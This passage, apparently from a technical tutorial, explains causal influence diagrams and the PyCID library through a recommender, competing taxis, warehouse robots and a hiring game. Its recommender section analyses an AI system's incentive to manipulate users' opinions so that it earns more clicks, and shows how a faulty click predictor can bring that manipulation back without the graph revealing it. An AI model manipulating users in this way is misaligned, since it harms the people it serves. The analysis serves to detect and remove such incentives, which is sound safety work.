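The value of control, shown in the bottom row, falls as the incentive grows. With full control over opinions, the recommender could make every user click, so the value of control is the gap between its actual click rate and 1. The better the recommender gets at changing opinions through its posts, the less it would gain from full control. A designer who used the value of control to measure the danger would rank these three recommenders in the wrong order.

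### What PyCID can measure

Unfortunately, value of control is easier to compute in PyCID than the strength of an instrumental control incentive. The issue list on Ecosyste.ms marks a request to add numbers for both value of information and value of control as closed, which suggests that the developers added both. Requests for the strength of instrumental control incentives and for a value-of-information test in diagrams with several agents were still open.

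Measuring that strength generally requires a structural causal model, which PyCID did not support, but a small change to the diagram is enough for the recommender. The user adds a chance node `Q` that copies `P`, and draws the arrow into `I` from `Q` instead of from `P`. After solving the model and installing the best rule, the user computes the expected utility given `M` twice, first without an intervention and then with one that sets `Q` to the other feed. The strength in the table is the first value minus the second. This works because the posts affect opinions through a single arrow, which the user can redirect without changing the model's other effects.

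Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria do not help compare the strength of different incentives, but a designer can use them to rule an incentive out.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues propose a redesign that rewards the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. In the diagram, `PC` (predicted clicks) replaces `C` as the utility. It has arrows from the posts and `M`, but none from the influenced opinions.

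Opinions now have no path to the utility, so PyCID no longer lists `I` among the instrumental control incentives. The arrow from posts to opinions is still there because posts can still change users' opinions, but those changes don't affect the reward. The incentive on predicted clicks remains, as it should, since the recommender still has to choose posts that the user is likely to want. Later researchers generalised this idea under the name "path-specific objectives".

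This answer is more useful than the earlier list because soundness guarantees that it holds for every choice of numbers. It also depends mostly on arrows that the designers control, since they decide what goes into the reward, even though they can't decide how easily users change their minds.

With *s* = 0.9 and a predictor that scores each feed by the *original* user's probability of clicking on it, the best policy is again to follow the model. The angry feed now reaches only the users whom the model classifies as angry. A fifth of them really prefer calm posts, and nine in ten of those convert, so 9 per cent of all users convert instead of 45. The change also lowers the actual probability of a click from 0.95 to 0.89.

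The remaining 9 per cent are a side effect. The doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) adds the concept of an *impact incentive* for an agent's tendency to influence a variable, whether or not the influence helps it gain utility. A designer who cares about the users' opinions as such should also check for an impact incentive, because the absence of an instrumental control incentive does not rule one out.

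The forum post *Counterfactual control incentives* describes a similar problem in an online game. An AI system picks each player's opponent and is rewarded when players spend money. It can match a new player with somebody who owns an expensive item. The new player loses, concludes that the item is the key to success, and buys it. Computing the reward from the player's original ranking of the items would remove the incentive to change that ranking. But the system would still try to sell items, and its choice of opponents would still affect what players believe.

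The repair also depends on how the developers train the predictor. Everitt and colleagues warn that its predictions must not include the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions, and suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would receive if the user saw only that post. Suppose *s* = 0.9 and the developers instead train it on records of whole feeds. In these records, users who are calm according to the model click on 92 per cent of angry feeds and 80 per cent of calm ones. The predictor therefore scores the angry feed higher, and the recommender again shows it to everyone and converts 45 per cent of users.

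This faulty version has the same diagram as the good one, because the score still depends only on `M` and `P`. PyCID would correctly find no instrumental control incentive on opinions, yet users would be no better off than before the redesign. A test on the graph can't detect the manipulation, because it now comes from the predictor's numbers.

### Several decisions

All four criteria assume a single decision, but a real recommender makes many. Everitt and colleagues argue that one decision is enough to model supervised learning, problems where each choice stands alone, and the choice of a whole policy at once. The calm or angry feed above is an example of the last kind because it treats a series of posts as one choice. As a result, the analysis can't show what the recommender would gain from an observation halfway through the series.

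Completeness is hard to extend because proving it requires finding probabilities and utilities that produce the incentive. For value of information with one decision, a guessing game is enough. The observation is a fair coin flip, and the utility is 1 if the decision matches it and 0 otherwise. The agent's expected utility is 1 if it sees the coin and 0.5 if it doesn't, so seeing the coin is worth 0.5.

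If another decision by the same agent comes between the coin and the utility, the agent has to match that earlier decision instead of the coin. It can plan to choose heads both times, so it no longer has anything to guess and the coin has no value to it.

van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, overcame this difficulty with what they call a tree of systems. A system is a set of paths that can make an observation valuable to one decision. Where its paths run through another decision, that decision needs a system of its own, which gives it a reason to pass the information on.

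They proved that the criterion Nilsson and Lauritzen published in 2000, already known to be sound, is also complete. To apply it, one deletes the arrows from observations that are not requisite, retesting the rest after each deletion because removing one arrow can make another useless. Some choice of numbers makes an observation valuable if and only if its arrow remains.

The theorem applies only to soluble diagrams, which van Merwijk and colleagues equate with diagrams that have sufficient recall, and only to observations of chance nodes. An agent that can plan its earlier decision in advance does not need to observe that decision later, even when the graph makes the observation requisite.

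Both limits apply to a recommender that chooses one feed in the morning and another in the evening. Suppose it sees the model each time, and evening clicks depend on the evening feed and on the user's opinions, which the morning feed influences. If the recommender also remembers the morning feed, the diagram is soluble, and the criterion shows that consulting the model again in the evening can be valuable. Remembering the morning feed has no value, since the recommender can work out from the model which feed it chose. But if we delete the arrow for this memory, the best evening rule depends on the morning rule, so the diagram is no longer soluble and the theorem no longer applies.

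*Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) examines a proposed criterion for declaring an observation useless in diagrams that are not soluble. The criterion has several conditions. The paper proves that some of them are necessary, meaning that the observation can be valuable if any of them fails. Whether the others are necessary is still open.

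Research on the incentives concerned with influence has progressed less. Carey's thesis discusses settings with several decisions, but claims complete criteria for these incentives only in settings with one decision. The two-feed recommender shows part of the difficulty. A path from the morning feed to the evening's clicks may run through the evening decision, and an optimal evening rule may ignore the information that arrives along that path. A path from the decision through the variable to the utility is therefore no longer enough to show that the incentive can arise.

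It is unclear how much of this PyCID can do. In 2021, Fox and colleagues listed incentives in diagrams with several decisions as future work, and the following year van Merwijk and colleagues said they were sharing an open-source implementation of their criterion. Yet on the package's PyPI page, Fox and colleagues still describe the incentive functions as being for single-decision diagrams. They don't mention impact incentives there, and the last change to the code came before both the thesis and the 2024 paper on insoluble diagrams.

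`admits_voi_list` takes the name of a decision as an argument, so it may accept a diagram with several decisions. Anyone who wants to rely on it should first test it on a case with a known answer, such as the two-feed recommender. pyAgrum may be safer for this question, because its `reducedLIMID` method presumably carries out the same repeated deletion. In a soluble diagram, an arrow from a chance node that remains after the deletion marks an observation that can be valuable.

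## Two competing taxis: computing equilibria and subgames

The recommender was the only decision-maker in its diagram. When several agents pursue their own goals, a program has to search for policies that are best replies to one another. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with two autonomous taxis owned by different companies. Taxi 1 stops at either an expensive hotel or the cheap one next to it, and taxi 2 sees where before choosing. Guests of the expensive hotel tip better, but taxis at the same hotel compete for guests.

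Each cell below gives taxi 1's payoff and then taxi 2's:

| | Taxi 2 at the expensive hotel | Taxi 2 at the cheap hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi 1 at the expensive hotel | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |
| Taxi 1 at the cheap hotel | 3, 5 | 1, 1 |

### Three equilibria and an empty threat

Taxi 1 has two deterministic policies. Taxi 2 has four, because its policy must specify a hotel for each of its two possible observations. To find the equilibria, we work out taxi 1's best reply to each of these four policies and then check whether taxi 2 could do better against that reply by switching policies.

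| Taxi 2's policy | Taxi 1's best reply | Payoffs | Could taxi 2 gain by changing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always expensive | Cheap (3 rather than 2) | 3, 5 | No |
| Always cheap | Expensive (5 rather than 1) | 5, 3 | No |
| Whichever hotel taxi 1 did not choose | Expensive (5 rather than 3) | 5, 3 | No |
| The same hotel as taxi 1 | Expensive (2 rather than 1) | 2, 2 | Yes, by going to the cheap hotel for 3 |

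The first three rows are Nash equilibria. In the first, taxi 2 in effect threatens to follow taxi 1 to the expensive hotel. If taxi 1 believes the threat, it goes to the cheap hotel and taxi 2 collects 5. But if taxi 1 went to the expensive hotel anyway, taxi 2 would get 2 by carrying out the threat and 3 by going to the cheap hotel, so game theorists call the threat non-credible. The first row is still an equilibrium because taxi 2 never has to carry out the threat.

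The second row has a similar flaw. If taxi 1 went to the cheap hotel, taxi 2 would follow it there and get 1, when it could get 5 at the expensive hotel. The third row is the only one in which taxi 2 chooses well whatever taxi 1 does. It is the game's only *subgame perfect* equilibrium, meaning that the policies remain an equilibrium in every part of the game that can be solved independently.

If the taxis may randomise, there are infinitely many equilibria. For example, taxi 2's threat keeps taxi 1 away from the expensive hotel as long as taxi 2 would carry it out with probability at least two-thirds.

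Subgame perfection assumes that taxi 2 can reconsider once it sees where taxi 1 has stopped. This is questionable for a machine. If taxi 2's company could fix the program in advance and prove to its rival that the taxi always goes to the expensive hotel, the threat would be credible. The diagram would then need an earlier decision in which the company chooses the program.

The code below, slightly condensed from Fox and colleagues, defines the game in PyCID. It uses version 0.2.6 syntax and needs a few changes for current versions.

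```python
import pycid

macid = pycid.MACID(
    [("D1", "D2"), ("D1", "U1"), ("D1", "U2"),
     ("D2", "U1"), ("D2", "U2")],
    agent_decisions={1: ["D1"], 2: ["D2"]},
    agent_utilities={1: ["U1"], 2: ["U2"]},
)
hotels = ["e", "c"]
payoff = [[2, 5], [3, 1]]  # row: own hotel; column: the rival's
macid.add_cpds(
    D1=hotels,
    D2=hotels,
    U1=lambda d1, d2: payoff[hotels.index(d1)][hotels.index(d2)],
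    U2=lambda d1, d2: payoff[hotels.index(d2)][hotels.index(d1)],
)
print(macid.get_all_pure_ne())
print(macid.get_all_pure_spe())
```

The first `print` lists the three equilibria in the table, and the second lists only the subgame perfect one. "Pure" means that no agent randomises.

### Which decisions rely on which

A program has to work out which decisions rely on which others to find the parts of a game that it can solve separately. Koller and Milch call one decision *strategically relevant* to another if an agent has to consider the rule for the first to optimise the second. They showed how to test for this using the graph, and Hammond and colleagues extended the test to chance and utility nodes, calling it *r-reachability*.

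To test whether a node V matters to a decision D, we give V a new parent that has no other connections and stands for whatever determines V's rule or probability table. We then treat D and everything the agent observes at D as known. V is r-reachable from D if the new parent is *not* d-separated from the agent's utilities downstream of D. Some text versions of the 2021 paper omit the "not", which reverses the test.

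For taxi 1, we add a new parent to `D2` and treat `D1` as known. The path from the new parent through `D2` to `U1` is a chain whose middle node is unknown, so it is open, and taxi 1 relies on taxi 2's rule. For taxi 2, we add a new parent to `D1`. Taxi 2 observes `D1`, which blocks every path from the new parent to `U2`, so taxi 2 doesn't need to know the rule that led taxi 1 to its choice.

The relevance graph shows these results. In the 2021 paper, an arrow runs from each decision to the decisions it relies on, so the taxi game has a single arrow from `D1` to `D2`. In the 2023 paper, the arrows point the other way.

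In the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither prisoner sees what the other does. Each decision is r-reachable from the other, so the relevance graph is a cycle. Confessing saves a prisoner a year whatever the other does, so neither would be better off knowing the other's policy. Fox and colleagues conclude that each would, which is true only of some other games with the same graph. Like the criteria for incentives, r-reachability guarantees only that a rule matters for *some* choice of numbers. A program that relies on the graph will treat the two decisions as interdependent and do a little unnecessary work.

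### Subgames

A subgame of a diagram is a set of nodes that contains every node r-reachable from any of its decisions and every node on a directed path between two of its members. The first condition ensures that nothing outside the set can change which choices are best inside it.

Taxi 2's decision and utility form a subgame on their own. Taxi 1's decision relies on taxi 2's, so any subgame that includes it must include both decisions. PyCID's method `decs_in_each_maid_subgame` therefore returns two sets, `D2` alone and `D1` with `D2`. The smaller subgame has two versions, one for each hotel that taxi 1 may have chosen. A subgame perfect equilibrium must be a Nash equilibrium in both versions and in the whole game.

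Larger games may contain groups of decisions that rely on one another. The program merges each such group into one node of the relevance graph. The merged graph never has a cycle, so at least one group relies on no other, and the program can start there.

In Koller and Milch's example, a road is under construction. Whenever it reaches a new pair of plots, the two owners each put up one of three kinds of building. With six owners, PyCID finds three groups of two. The last pair forms the smallest subgame, followed by the middle pair and then the first. Nowicki's course slides, *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, compare the size of this game's diagram with the size of its game tree. With 2*n* owners, the diagram has about 6*n* variables and the tree has about 3 to the power of 2*n* endings, so 20 owners give about 60 variables and about 3.5 billion endings.

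### Solving the last subgame first

The solution procedure that Hammond and colleagues published in 2021 is a modified version of Koller and Milch's. It goes through these steps:

1. Give every decision a starting rule that uses each option with some probability.
2. List the subgames so that each one comes before the smaller ones it contains. If several subgames have the same decisions, keep the one with the fewest nodes.
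3. Take the last subgame on the list. If it has one decision without a final rule, choose the option with the highest expected utility for each setting of the nodes outside. If it has several, they rely on one another, so convert the subgame into a game tree and pass it to a separate solver.
4. Fix the rules found in this way, which turns those decisions into chance nodes.
5. Move back to the previous subgame and repeat until every decision has a final rule.

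In the taxi game, the program solves taxi 2's decision first. If taxi 1 is at the expensive hotel, taxi 2 gets 2 by going there too and 3 by going to the cheap one, so it goes to the cheap one. If taxi 1 is at the cheap hotel, taxi 2 gets 5 at the expensive hotel and 1 at the cheap one, so it goes to the expensive one. Taxi 2's decision now behaves like a chance node whose outcome is always the other hotel. Taxi 1 therefore gets 5 at the expensive hotel and 3 at the cheap one, so it picks the expensive one.

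Working backwards saves a lot of computation even in a simple game. Suppose five taxis choose in turn between two options, and each sees all the earlier choices. The fifth taxi could face any of 16 situations, so it has 65,536 possible deterministic policies. Together, the five taxis have about 2.1 billion combinations of these policies, but working backwards requires only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 comparisons. A game tree allows the same saving, because the subgames of the diagram and the tree correspond one to one when every agent sees everything that has happened.

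### Ties and mistakes

An agent may be indifferent between its options, and its choice can matter to the others. Hammond and colleagues give an example in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. A warehouse robot fills orders either quickly or slowly, and it sometimes breaks things when it hurries. A second robot sees how fast the first one is moving and decides whether to patrol. Patrolling repairs any breakage but may get in the first robot's way. The expected payoffs, with the first robot's given first, are:

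| | Second robot patrols | Second robot stays put |
|---|---|---|
| First robot moves quickly | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| First robot moves slowly | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

Backward induction starts with the second robot, whose best response is to patrol if the first moves quickly and to stay put otherwise. The first robot then gets 2 at either speed, so both speeds are part of a subgame perfect equilibrium, but the second robot gets 5 in one and 6 in the other. A solver that stopped at the first equilibrium it found would miss this difference. PyCID avoids this by copying its partial solution once for each tied option and completing every copy.

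*Trembling-hand perfection* can break such a tie by requiring each policy to remain a best reply when the other agents occasionally make mistakes. Formally, every agent must choose every option with at least some tiny probability, and the perfect equilibria are the limits of the resulting equilibria as these probabilities shrink to zero. If the first robot moves quickly and the second mistakenly stays put, the first gets 4 instead of 2. If the first robot moves slowly and the second mistakenly patrols, the first gets 1 instead of 2. The first robot therefore does better by moving quickly when the second might make a mistake, so only the equilibrium in which it moves quickly survives.

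The idea is also useful in games with no smaller subgames. In another of Hammond and colleagues' examples, the security agencies of two governments each use an algorithm that decides whether to launch a cyberattack on the other. It is an equilibrium for both to attack and also for neither to attack. But an agency is no worse off attacking if the other holds back, and it is better off attacking if the other attacks. Any chance of a mistaken attack therefore makes attacking the better choice for both, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both to hold back.

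The paper lists subgame perfect equilibria among those the code can compute, but not trembling-hand ones. In a game with two agents, no trembling-hand equilibrium uses a weakly dominated strategy, which is one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Gambit, an open-source collection of programs for solving games, can identify these strategies, so a user can rule out the equilibria that use them.

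### From diagram to game tree

Gambit accepts games in extensive form, as trees of every possible sequence of moves. To convert a diagram, a program orders the nodes so that parents precede children, then splits every branch of the tree on each node in turn. Branches from chance nodes get probabilities from the tables, and the ends of the tree get the payoffs. If the agent has observed the same things at two points that belong to the same decision, the program puts both points in one *information set*, which means that the agent can't distinguish them.

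Each extra node with two values doubles the number of endings, so the tree grows exponentially. PyCID limits the growth by branching only on decisions and the variables agents observe when making them, and averaging over the rest. In the warehouse, nobody observes whether anything has broken, so the tree has four endings instead of eight. The smaller tree is enough to find the equilibria, though not always enough to reconstruct the original diagram.

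Even so, two decisions that each depend on three different two-valued observations involve eight variables, so the game tree has 256 endings. With six observations each, it would have 16,384. Solving the subgames separately helps because the program builds a tree only for each group of decisions that rely on one another, with the rules for later decisions already fixed. This saves little when a single group contains most of the decisions. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) makes this criticism of Koller and Milch's algorithm, which exploits only coarse structure in the diagram and otherwise has to solve ordinary game trees.

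Hammond and colleagues also describe the reverse conversion. The taxi game's tree has two points where taxi 2 chooses, and nothing in the tree shows that they are the same real-world decision. The user has to supply this information, or the resulting diagram will have an unnecessary decision.

They say that a diagram can represent any game in no more space than a tree, and often in exponentially less, but this depends on storing each node's probabilities in a compact branching form. The guarantee doesn't cover PyCID, which stores full tables. When different moves lead to quite different continuations, these tables can be full of impossible combinations, as happened when the wildcatter skipped the seismic test.

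### Subgames that the tree hides

A diagram can have subgames that the corresponding tree lacks. Suppose taxi 1's battery may be low, only taxi 1 can see this, and a low battery reduces its payoff by 0.1 wherever it stops. The three pure equilibria remain, since the battery affects both of taxi 1's options equally.

In the tree, taxi 2 now has two points at which it sees taxi 1 outside the expensive hotel, one for each state of the battery. It can't tell them apart, so they belong to one information set. A subgame of a tree has to be a complete branch that doesn't split any information set. These two points lie on different branches, so the only subgame is the entire game. All three equilibria are therefore subgame perfect, including the one that depends on an empty threat.

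In the diagram, the battery has no open path to taxi 2's utility once taxi 2 has seen where taxi 1 stopped, so taxi 2's decision is still a subgame and PyCID still rejects the threat. Subgame perfection can therefore be a stricter requirement in a diagram than in the equivalent tree, and PyCID may find fewer subgame perfect equilibria than a tree solver even when both are correct.

### How much time the subgames save

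In 2021, Hammond and colleagues said their procedure is never slower than solving the equivalent tree and is exponentially faster in many cases, but they reported no timings. The appendix to the 2023 paper gives timings for a game designed to show the advantage.

In this game, all the agents simultaneously place a coin heads or tails up. The first agent gets 1 if every coin shows heads, and 0 otherwise. The other agents form pairs, and each pair plays matching pennies, in which one agent wins if their coins match and the other wins if they differ. The losing agent in a pair would always win by turning over its coin, so neither the pair nor the whole game has an equilibrium without randomisation. The only equilibrium of matching pennies is for both agents to choose heads half the time.

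The tree has no smaller subgames, because no agent sees another's coin. In the diagram, each pair is a subgame, because its members' payoffs depend only on each other. With nine agents, the program can solve four small games with four endings each and then consider the first agent. Heads gives that agent an expected payoff of 1/256, since the agent is rewarded only if all eight other coins show heads. Tails gives nothing, so heads is the best choice.

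Hammond and colleagues timed both approaches with PyCID and Gambit for games of one to nine agents, averaging over seven runs. With nine agents, solving the diagram was faster by three orders of magnitude. The tree for nine agents has only 512 endings, so the main obstacle was probably having to find nine players' probabilities at once instead of two at a time.

The experiment supports the claim that subgames can save a lot of time, but four unrelated pairs are the ideal case for splitting up a game. The paper acknowledges that the two approaches should take about the same time if neither the diagram nor the tree has any smaller subgames. The Prisoner's Dilemma is one such game. The time saved on a realistic game depends on its relevance graph, which PyCID can draw before the user enters any numbers.

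PyCID can also simplify a game before solving it. In 2007, Avi Pfeffer and Ya'akov Gal identified four *reasoning patterns*, including manipulation and signalling, which are the ways an agent can have a reason to care about one of its own decisions. PyCID tests for each pattern using a graphical criterion. If a decision fits none of the patterns, the agent has no reason to prefer one option to another. According to the 2021 paper, later work used the patterns to find equilibria faster, and PyCID can remove arrows using these patterns and Koller and Milch's test for information that an agent can ignore.

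### Gambit's solvers

PyCID can find equilibria in which no agent randomises without using another library. As of the 2023 paper, it found randomised equilibria only in two-agent games, using the Python library Nashpy. Ecosyste.ms lists a closed proposal to connect PyCID to Gambit's Python interface for randomised equilibria. Users can also export any game to a file and open it in Gambit.

They then have to choose a solver, and the choice affects which equilibria they see. Gambit's *Equilibrium computation*, a page of its documentation, describes ten:

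| Solver | Players | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| `enumpure` | Any number | All equilibria without randomisation |
| `enummixed` | Two | Every corner point of the set of equilibria |
| `enumpoly` | Any number | All equilibria, with an exception for game trees |
| `lp` | Two, with payoffs that always add up to the same total | One equilibrium |
| `lcp` | Two | The equilibria that its search paths can reach |
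| `logit` | Any number | The end of one path of increasingly accurate choices |
| `simpdiv`, `liap` | Any number | Approximate equilibria |
| `ipa`, `gnm` | Any number | Equilibria that it can reach from a given starting point |

The taxi game has infinitely many equilibria, so no program can list them all, but they form two continuous ranges whose ends are the "corner points". In one range, taxi 1 goes to the expensive hotel and taxi 2 to the cheap one, while taxi 2's plan for what to do if taxi 1 chose the cheap hotel can be anything. The ends of this range are two of the pure equilibria. In the other range, taxi 2 threatens to follow taxi 1 to the expensive hotel with a probability between two-thirds and one. `enummixed` should therefore return four equilibria, the three pure ones and the one with a probability of exactly two-thirds. `lp` is unsuitable because the taxis' payoffs add up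 to 2, 4 or 8, depending on where they stop.

For more than two players, `enumpoly` is the only solver in the table that searches for all equilibria, including randomised ones. It tries different combinations of options that the players might use with positive probability. All the options a player uses must give that player the same expected payoff, which yields a system of polynomial equations. The program divides the space of possible solutions into ever smaller cells until each contains at most one equilibrium. On a game tree, however, it returns only one equilibrium for each distribution over the endings. In the taxi game, the subgame perfect equilibrium and the "always cheap" one both lead to taxi 1 at the expensive hotel and taxi 2 at the cheap one, so the program might return only the equilibrium that isn't subgame perfect. A user who wants subgame perfection has to check what the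 policy does in situations that never occur when it is followed.

The approximate methods give weaker guarantees. `simpdiv` lays a grid over the probabilities players can assign to their actions and refines it until no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. `liap` starts at random points and tries to reduce a function that is zero only at an equilibrium. According to Gambit, it may not find one. `logit` models players who choose better options more often but still make errors, and gradually reduces those errors. It traces only one path as it does this, so it can miss other equilibria.

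### When equilibria are hard to find or don't exist

Finding even an approximate randomised equilibrium is *PPAD-complete*, as the 2023 paper notes. PPAD-complete problems always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. This result concerns the worst case, and many individual games are easy to solve. With three or more players, the exact probabilities may be irrational even if every payoff is a whole number, so a program may only be able to approximate them.

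A game may also have no equilibrium if an agent forgets. Suppose one company owns two taxis that can't communicate, and a rival owns a third. Each taxi chooses one of two hotels without seeing the others' choices. The company wins if its two taxis choose the same hotel and the rival chooses the other one. Otherwise the rival wins. The company is one agent with two decisions, and neither decision can depend on the other.

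If the company's two taxis and the rival each toss a coin to choose a hotel, the company wins a quarter of the time. Sending both taxis to one hotel would win half the time against a rival who tosses a coin. But the rival's best reply would be to go to that hotel every time, and the company would then switch to the other. No set of policies is stable if each taxi has to randomise separately. If the company instead tosses one coin for both taxis, and the rival still tosses its own, the company wins half the time and neither side can improve.

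PyCID's decision rules form *behavioural* policies, which randomise separately at each decision, whereas a *mixed* policy randomises once in advance. Hammond and colleagues show that an equilibrium in behavioural policies always exists if every agent has sufficient recall, meaning that the agent's own decisions do not rely on one another in a cycle. Under the same condition, working backwards through the subgames also produces a subgame perfect equilibrium. The company with two taxis lacks sufficient recall, because the best hotel for each taxi depends on the decision rule for the other.

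Allowing mixed policies ensures that a Nash equilibrium exists, but not that a subgame perfect one does. Hammond and colleagues construct a four-agent game that has no subgame perfect equilibrium, because the shared coin toss links two decisions that the graph shows as independent. An agent whose decision seemed separate may then need to know another agent's policy. Anyone modelling a team, or a single system whose parts cannot share information, should therefore check the relevance graph for cycles within one agent before relying on a subgame perfect solution.

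PyCID may also fail on games that do have an equilibrium. The list on Ecosyste.ms includes an open report titled "NE does not calculate for perfect recall MACID", with no cause given. Perfect recall guarantees an equilibrium, but players may have to randomise, so a search for pure equilibria could correctly return nothing. Perfect recall could also have made the number of policies too large to search. To tell a limit of the method from a fault in the program, a user can export the game to Gambit and run `enumpure` first. If that also returns nothing, the game has no pure equilibrium and the user needs a solver that allows randomisation.

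## A hiring game: interventions before and after agents choose

An equilibrium predicts how agents will behave in a game as it stands. Someone who plans to change the game also needs to know whether the agents will learn of the change in time to adapt. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a hiring game, a version of a 1973 model by the economist Michael Spence.

A worker is either hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated system then offers the worker a job or rejects them. The system receives the worker's education as an input, but not their temperament. A job is worth 5 to the worker. University costs a hard-working person 1 and a lazy one 2, and it makes nobody more useful to the firm. Each cell gives the worker's payoff and then the firm's:

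| | Job offer | Rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-working, university | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
| Hard-working, no university | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
| Lazy, university | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Lazy, no university | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

If an applicant is hard-working with probability *h*, hiring them is worth 3*h* − 2(1 − *h*) to the firm and rejecting them is worth −*h*. Hiring is therefore better when *h* is above one third. A system with no information about its applicants would hire them all, since half are hard-working.

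### Three families of equilibria

| | Worker's rule | System's rule | Worker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attends | Never go to university | Hire everyone without a degree; hire graduates with any probability *q* | 5 |
| Some attend | Go half the time if hard-working, never if lazy | Hire all graduates; hire others with probability 4/5 | 4 |
| Everyone attends | Always go | Hire all graduates; hire others with any probability *q* up to 3/5 | 3.5 |

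When nobody attends, the lack of a degree gives no information about a worker, so the system hires everyone. Because it never encounters a graduate, any rule for graduates is compatible with this equilibrium.

When some people attend, every graduate is hard-working. Among people without a degree, lazy workers outnumber hard-working ones by two to one, so *h* is exactly one third and the system is indifferent between hiring and rejecting them. It hires them with probability 4/5, which makes hard-working people indifferent between attending and not, because they get 5 − 1 = 4 with a degree and 4/5 × 5 = 4 without one. Lazy people don't attend because they would get only 3 with a degree.

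When everyone attends, the system again learns nothing from a degree, but workers still get one because they are less likely to be hired without it. If the system hires a worker without a degree with probability *q*, a lazy worker gets 3 by attending and 5*q* by staying away, so everyone attends only if *q* is at most 3/5.

The firm's expected payoff is 0.5 in all three cases. Subgame perfection doesn't narrow the list, because each decision relies on the other and the only subgame is the whole game.

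### Why a causal question has several answers

Suppose we learn that the worker went to university and want to know their expected payoff. If nobody attends in equilibrium, we could not have observed this. If only some attend, the worker must be hard-working and gets 4. If everyone attends, the expected payoff is 3.5. Hammond and colleagues therefore define the answer as a set with one value for each equilibrium that fits the observation, here 3.5 and 4.

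A user who wants a single answer has to make the question more specific. They can ask whether a statement holds in every equilibrium, ask for the lowest and highest values across the equilibria, or assign probabilities to the equilibria and take an average. The game does not include these probabilities, so the user has to supply them.

### Forcing the worker to attend

Suppose somebody forces the worker to go to university after both sides have fixed their policies. The system isn't informed of this and keeps its rule. The worker is still equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, so university costs 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 on average.

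- *Some attend, or everyone attends.* The system hires all graduates, so the worker gets 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.
- *Nobody attends.* The system hires a graduate with probability *q*, so the worker gets 5*q* − 1.5. This is −1.5 if the system rejects graduates and 3.5 if it hires them.

The answer can be any value from −1.5 to 3.5, because *q* may be any probability. Hammond and colleagues give only −1.5 and 3.5, which are the only possible values if the system doesn't randomise.

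If some workers attend university, one who *chose* to go gets 4, while one who was *forced* to go gets 3.5. This is because choosing to attend, unlike being forced to, is evidence that the worker is hard-working and has the lower cost.

### Announcing a lottery

The second intervention is a lottery that sends half of all workers to university, regardless of temperament. The firm learns of the lottery before the system computes its rule. Graduates and non-graduates are now equally likely to be hard-working, so *h* is one half for both groups and the system's best rule is to hire everyone. The worker always gets the job and pays for university half the time, so the expected payoff is 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25.

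This question has a single answer, although the original game has many equilibria, because fixing the worker's rule leaves only the system with a choice, and the system has only one best rule. The lottery also can't be treated as an observation, because the worker doesn't follow that rule in any equilibrium of the original game.

The same arithmetic gives the two remaining combinations, a compulsory university place that the firm knows about and a lottery that it doesn't:

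| Worker's expected payoff | Firm doesn't know | Firm knows |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must attend | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Lottery | 1.75 to 4.25 | 4.25 |

In this game, announcing the change always gives the worker the highest payoff they could have received had it been kept secret. But whether the announced lottery helps the worker depends on how people behaved before. It lowers their payoff by 0.75 if nobody attended, and raises it by 0.25 if some did and by 0.75 if everyone did.

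### Mechanism variables

Hammond and colleagues call an intervention *pre-policy* if the agents can adapt to it and *post-policy* if they cannot. The distinction depends on what the agents know when they choose their rules, not on when the intervention is made, so a change made in advance but kept secret is post-policy.

Every node gets an extra parent, called a *mechanism variable*, so that one graph can represent both kinds of intervention. Its value is the whole probability or payoff table for a chance or utility node, and the whole decision rule for a decision. The test for r-reachability added such a parent temporarily, but here the parents stay in the graph. Arrows between them show which tables and rules an agent takes into account when it chooses its own rule.

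In the hiring game, the worker's rule has arrows from the system's rule, the temperament table and the worker's payoff table. The system's rule has arrows from the worker's rule, the temperament table and the firm's payoff table. The worker's rule needs an arrow from the temperament table because that table affects which rules are optimal, even though workers know their own temperament. For example, if no worker were lazy, any instruction for lazy workers would count as optimal.

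The two decision rules depend on each other, so their mechanism variables form a cycle, although the graph of ordinary nodes has none. Each decision's mechanism variable has a *rationality relation*, which specifies the rules the agent might choose given the variables that point to it. These are usually the best responses, and because several may be equally good, a relation is used rather than a function. When the relations require best responses and each agent has one decision, a set of rules that satisfies every relation is a Nash equilibrium. A modeller can also use other relations, such as one for agents that stop searching once they find a nearly optimal rule.

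Each intervention now has its own place in the graph:

- To force attendance secretly, delete the arrows into the worker's *decision* and set it to "university". The arrows between the two rules are untouched, so the system's rule stays as it was.
- To announce the lottery, delete the arrows into the worker's *rule* and set it to "attend with probability one half". The arrow from there to the system's rule remains, so the system's rule changes in response.

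An announced tax or subsidy works like the lottery, except that it changes the mechanism variable of a payoff.

### What counterfactuals need in addition

A counterfactual question combines an observation with an intervention that contradicts it. For example, we observe that a worker did not go to university and ask what they would have got if they had. Answering such questions in general requires a *structural causal game*, the multi-agent form of a structural causal model, with a separate noise variable for every node. We use the observation to update the probabilities of the noise, make the intervention, and then compute the result.

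If some workers attend university, a worker who stayed away is lazy with probability two thirds. Attending would have cost them 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3 on average, and the system hires all graduates, so they would have got 5 − 5/3, about 3.33. If nobody attends, we learn nothing about a worker's type from their staying away, and the answer is 5*q* − 1.5 as before. Hammond and colleagues give 3.5 as the only answer, which doesn't follow from their own list of equilibria and must be a slip.

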